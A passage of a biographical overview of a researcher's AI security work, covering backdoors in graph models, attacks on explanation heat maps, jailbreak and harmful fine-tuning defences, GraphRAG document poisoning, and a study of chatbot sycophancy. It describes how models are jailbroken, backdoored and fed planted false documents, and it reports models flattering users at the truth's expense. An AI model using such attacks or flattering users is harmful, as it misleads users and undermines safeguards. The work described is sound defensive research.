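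Tailored triggers are also harder to find. Defences such as NeuralCleanse search for one small change that pushes many inputs into the same category, but a tailored trigger varies from graph to graph. Links are also either present or absent, so a defender can't adjust a candidate trigger gradually, as they could the brightness of a pixel. The survey describes the attack as one of the pioneering ones and lists several that followed, including backdoors that affect a model's predictions about links.

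### Explanations as a safeguard

If automatic checks are unreliable, a person might catch an attack by looking at why the model made its decision. Some tools produce a heat map showing which parts of an image mattered most to the answer. A doctor who saw that a diagnosis was based on a corner of the photograph away from the lesion would have reason to distrust it.

Xinyang Zhang, Ningfei Wang and colleagues, including Ting Wang, tested this idea in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, which ALPS Lab lists among its 2020 USENIX Security Symposium papers. They created adversarial inputs that both changed the model's answer and steered the heat map towards one the attacker had chosen. The doctor would see a wrong diagnosis with a plausible explanation. The attack worked on four main types of explanation tool, in tests that included skin cancer diagnosis. The researchers traced the weakness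 partly to the fact that the heat map only approximates how the model reaches its answer. This gap lets an attacker find inputs that produce both a wrong answer and the chosen heat map.

Explanations proved more useful in TrojanZoo, where Pang and colleagues found that backdoor defences became considerably more robust when they used information about how a model reaches its decisions. This is compatible with the 2020 paper, which concerns altered inputs to an unmodified model, whereas TrojanZoo concerns tampered models. But an attacker who controls both the model and the input has more freedom than the attacker in the 2020 paper, so a normal-looking heat map is weak evidence that a model is safe.

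### Other work and awards

The defensive tools are the hardest part of the CAREER plan to judge. Wang's poster describes tools for checking a model before use, testing it once it is part of a system, monitoring it in operation and removing any backdoor. The group and its collaborators published individual defences, including *FreeEagle* (2023), a method for detecting backdoors without access to any of the model's data. TrojanZoo's results suggest that turning such methods into dependable protection would be difficult.

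The poster also reports 19 papers in leading venues and two best paper awards. The only outright best paper winners that ALPS Lab lists are from Lehigh, in 2017 and 2018. Both predate the grant, so the count seems to include work that led up to it.

Wang's awards from the Penn State years were for work outside the backdoor research. A study of smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, was runner-up for best paper at the 2019 International Symposium on Empirical Software Engineering and Measurement. It examined how to determine the order in which such a program can carry out its instructions. In 2022, a paper on *NCScope*, a tool for analysing parts of Android apps, won an ACM SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper Award at the International Symposium on Software Testing and Analysis.

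The third was an honourable mention at CHI 2023, the main conference on how people use computers, for "AutoML in the Wild". AutoML software automatically chooses and tunes a machine learning model. Yuan Sun, Qiurong Song, Xinning Gui, Fenglong Ma and Wang interviewed people who used it in their work, asking what obstacles they met and how they got around them. Gui and Ma had joined the college in the same intake as Wang in 2019.

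## Stony Brook: language models, the laboratory and its people

Wang moved to Stony Brook, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY), for the start of the 2023-24 academic year. In *Welcome to Computer Science*, the department's announcement, Xiao wrote that Wang's appointment as SUNY Empire Innovation Associate Professor recognised his research achievements, including the CAREER award. The announcement also mentions an earlier post as a research scientist at Meta, without dates. Wang's own biographies omit this post.

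The title comes from a scheme for recruiting and keeping researchers with strong records. According to SUNY's *Empire Innovation Program*, its hires expand research in the university's priority fields and bring in significant outside funding. Wang's rank is associate professor, as it was at Penn State, and his Stony Brook page gave the same title in June 2026.

The three aims on that page, security, privacy and transparency, would also fit much of his earlier work. At Stony Brook he has pursued them largely in large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets round this training. "RobustKV", by Tanqiu Jiang, Wang and four colleagues, is a defence against jailbreaks. ALPS Lab lists it among its papers at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations.

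RobustKV removes some entries from a language model's working memory. As the model processes a prompt and generates an answer, it stores two sets of numbers, a key and a value, for each word or part of a word, so that it does not have to recalculate them for every new word. Once RobustKV removes an entry, the model can no longer use that part of the text. Removing the entries for a harmful request could therefore stop the model from acting on it.

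### A model that resists retraining

A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, but someone who has a copy of the model can fine-tune it on harmful questions and answers until it stops refusing. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10 examples, for less than $0.20. The paper's first author, Yuhui Wang, is a member of Ting Wang's laboratory.

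Wang's team designed SEAM to help honest publishers protect their models from people who download them and fine-tune them for harmful uses. In Wang's research on model reuse, the publisher was the attacker. Many existing defences only slow harmful fine-tuning, so an attacker can overcome them with more data or larger training steps. SEAM tries to make the harmful fine-tuning ruin the model.

At each small step of training, the computer calculates a gradient, the direction of change in the model's numbers that would increase its error fastest, and moves the numbers the opposite way. SEAM compares the gradient from harmful questions paired with harmful answers to the gradient from harmless questions paired with ordinary answers. It trains the model to lower their cosine similarity, which runs from 1 when the gradients point the same way to -1 when they point in opposite directions.

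The effect follows from a standard approximation. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to improve the harmful answers, the error on harmless questions changes by about

-η × ‖g_a‖ × ‖g_b‖ × cos(g_a, g_b)

where ‖g_a‖ and ‖g_b‖ are the lengths of the gradients. When the cosine is negative, the whole expression is positive, so each step towards harmful answers makes the harmless ones worse.

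An attacker who needed only a few steps would do little damage. SEAM therefore also raises the model's error on harmful answers in advance, which gives the attacker further to go. To keep the model usable, it trains on harmful questions paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. The complete quantity to minimise is

L = L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd

where L_ul stands for the unlearning of harmful answers, L_up for the refusals and L_sd for the similarity of the gradients. The weights α and β were 1 and 0.01 in the tests. Without the similarity term, models kept their general abilities after an attack, which confirms that this term causes the collapse. Without the refusals, the model's general performance was close to guesswork.

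Minimising the similarity exactly would require the Hessian, a table showing how changing each number in the model affects the gradient for every number. For a model with 7 billion numbers, the table would have about 49 billion billion entries. SEAM instead shifts the model's numbers slightly, recalculates the gradients and measures the change. This estimate is inaccurate if the shift is too large and numerically unstable if it is too small. Even with this shortcut, the similarity term roughly tripled the training time.

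The main tests used a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The defence barely affected ordinary performance, lowering the average score on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning from 51.6% to 50.8%. The team then attacked the model with 1,000 harmful examples that SEAM had not used, varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The table gives averages over 20 runs. "Harmfulness" is the average score a classifier gave the model's answers to harmful questions, and "general score" is the average on the four standard tests.

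| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General score, undefended | General score, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 2.6% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 3.1% | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 5.5% | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |

The protected model stayed harmless and useful under the weakest attack. The two strongest attacks reduced its general score to about 26%, roughly the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

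Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if harmfulness rose above 10% while the general score stayed above 30%. No attack in their main comparison met this standard, but one did in a separate test, where the team trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with seven others. That attack, the mildest in the test, raised harmfulness to 11.7% and left the general score at 49.7%. SEAM still helped, since the undefended model's harmfulness reached 27.1%.

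Another test hid harmful examples among harmless ones. When the harmful examples made up 20% of the data, the protected model's harmfulness reached 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. The protected model's general score stayed at 50.8%, so it narrowly avoided collapsing.

The team also found a collapsed model extremely hard to restore, but anyone who downloaded the model can keep the original file and start again with different settings. SEAM is therefore a strong deterrent only if no combination of settings works. The team tested attackers who also trained on harmless data or added random noise to the gradients. It left attacks designed specifically to add a harmful ability while preserving the others to future research. It also did not test very large models; the largest had 8 billion parameters.

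### Poisoned documents

An attacker can also mislead a language model without changing the model, by tampering with the text it is given. A model's training stops at some date and leaves gaps, so many systems look up documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A version called GraphRAG first turns the documents into a graph of things and their relations, then follows the links to answer questions that depend on several facts. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can try to plant false information in the graph.

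Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, tested how well GraphRAG withstands such poisoning. Stony Brook University lists the paper in the proceedings of the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The researchers began with an existing attack that plants a wrong answer to each question. On general-knowledge questions, it succeeded 88.4% of the time against ordinary RAG but 57.6% against GraphRAG. The gap was nearly as large for computer security, and smaller for geography and medicine.

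Liang and colleagues gave two reasons. The language model that builds the graph often processes the genuine text alongside the false text and keeps the genuine version. The search also favours points with many links, and a newly planted point has few.

But the graph also creates a weakness, because many questions can depend on the same relation, and one false relation can spoil the answers to all of them. An attack that exploits this succeeded on up to 98% of questions. The basic tests counted any wrong answer as a success, so that figure could include some mistakes the attack didn't cause.

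Most of the defences did little to stop the attack. Rewording the questions lowered its success rate by at most 2.9 percentage points, because the false relation stays in the graph however the question is phrased. Letting the model draw on its own knowledge lowered the rate by at most 5.8 points. A detector for machine-written text did barely better than chance when GPT-4o had written the planted passages.

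Recording the source of each passage was more promising. The team added a trust score to every passage, 5 out of 5 for clean sources and 3 out of 5 for questionable ones. On the general-knowledge questions, the attack's success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. However, the researchers knew which text they had planted, while a real operator would have to judge the sources without knowing. A false passage on a trusted site would also score 5 out of 5. Digital signatures for pre-trained models have the same limitation.

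### Flattery and trust

Chatbots can mislead people even without an attacker. Language models tend to agree with and praise their users even at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, studied how this affects trust. Yuan Sun, of the University of Florida, had earlier worked with Wang on the interviews about AutoML software. They presented the sycophancy study at the CHI conference in April 2026.

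The experiment separated agreement from compliments. It included 224 adults in the United States, each of whom discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. Sun and Wang chose this topic because opinion in a pilot survey was fairly evenly divided, with 45% positive and 40% negative. Every chatbot began with a balanced overview. Two then argued only for the user's side, one with frequent praise and the other in a neutral, professional tone. The remaining two kept presenting both sides, again with or without praise. The chats lasted about six minutes on average, and participants then rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7. These are the averages for how authentic it seemed:

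| Tone | Adopts the user's opinion | Keeps presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the complimentary chatbot seem less sincere and the neutral one more sincere. People trusted a chatbot more when it seemed authentic, so trust followed the same pattern. Many participants who received both praise and agreement were suspicious, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". Another participant, whose neutral chatbot had been instructed to take his side, doubted that programming explained its agreement. He wrote, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars".

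A company that answers complaints about flattery by removing only the compliments could therefore make the remaining bias harder to notice. Sun and Wang recommended that chatbots disclose when they are adapting to a user's opinions and keep a consistent position on important information.

The interaction between tone and agreement had a small effect, explaining about 2% of the variation in perceived authenticity, and it narrowly reached statistical significance (p = 0.033). Participants may also have barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81, a gap of 0.16 points, compared with 0.7 in a pilot test.

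The conversations did not change opinions about self-driving cars overall. Among people who started with a view for or against, 72.9% of those with the neutral, agreeing chatbot kept or strengthened that view, compared with 57.1% of those with the neutral, balanced one. These figures include people whose opinions did not change, so they are weak evidence that agreement hardens people's views.

### Students and collaborators

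ALPS Lab lists six current members: Tanqiu Jiang, Jiacheng Liang, Yuhui Wang, Rongyi Zhu, Ziyi Yin and Zian Wang. Most of them worked on the papers above. Jiang is first author of "RobustKV", and Liang and Yuhui Wang contributed equally as lead authors of the GraphRAG study.

The laboratory also lists eleven alumni, seven of whom went to companies. Ren Pang, Xinyang Zhang and Yujie Ji, who led much of the backdoor research at Lehigh and Penn State, went to Amazon. Changjiang Li went to the security company Palo Alto Networks, Ningfei Wang to Meta, Sam Nguyen to Google and Yifan Huang to Bloomberg. The other four went to universities: Tianyu Du to Zhejiang, Zhaohan Xi to Binghamton, Tinghao Xie to Princeton and Zheng Zhang to Northwestern.

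Xi's career followed Wang's moves closely. He took a master's degree at Lehigh from 2016 to 2018 and in January 2020 started a doctorate at Penn State, where he led the work on backdoors in graph neural networks. According to his website, he was a visiting scholar at Stony Brook from August 2023, when Wang arrived, until he finished the doctorate in May 2024. Binghamton University's *Our Faculty* page lists him as an assistant professor working on the security and privacy of AI and on its use in medicine.

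Four researchers from outside ALPS Lab appear repeatedly in the lab's list of Wang's publications. His work with Shouling Ji of Zhejiang University covers the widest range of topics, from a system for studying passwords in 2015, through research on identifying people in anonymous data, to backdoors and watermarks that identify text as machine-written. Xiapu Luo of Hong Kong Polytechnic University contributed to several of the main backdoor papers, but many of his other papers with Wang are about Android apps and blockchain programs.

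Fenglong Ma, a colleague from Penn State, shares Wang's interest in attacks on text and on models that handle both images and text. The two have also worked on predicting patients' health from medical records and jointly supervise Yin. Jinghui Chen began publishing with Wang while Wang was at Penn State. Their joint papers deal with adversarial text, backdoors and image generators, and one from 2025 proposes a way to stop users from extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions.

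### Teaching and public statements

In 2025 Wang taught *CSE590 Adversarial Machine Learning* at Stony Brook, a course with the same title as one he had developed under the CAREER project. The course covers current attacks and defences and the strengths and limits of each. Students need an undergraduate course in machine learning and some linear algebra and calculus. Each student presents a research paper, takes a midterm exam and carries out a project, alone or with a partner.

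Wang has also given a workshop talk on harmful fine-tuning, which he called malicious fine-tuning. In the abstract, he wrote that understanding of the risks of using language models where security is critical "remains insufficient". He described how a company that fine-tunes models for its customers can filter out malicious examples by looking at the activity they produce inside the model. For models that people fine-tune themselves, he proposed disrupting how harmful knowledge is distributed in the model.

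In the talk, Wang addresses a technical problem and takes no position on regulation or long-term dangers from AI. The other evidence of his views on AI risk comes from his papers, biographies and grant texts, including the call for more principled practices in the CAREER abstract.
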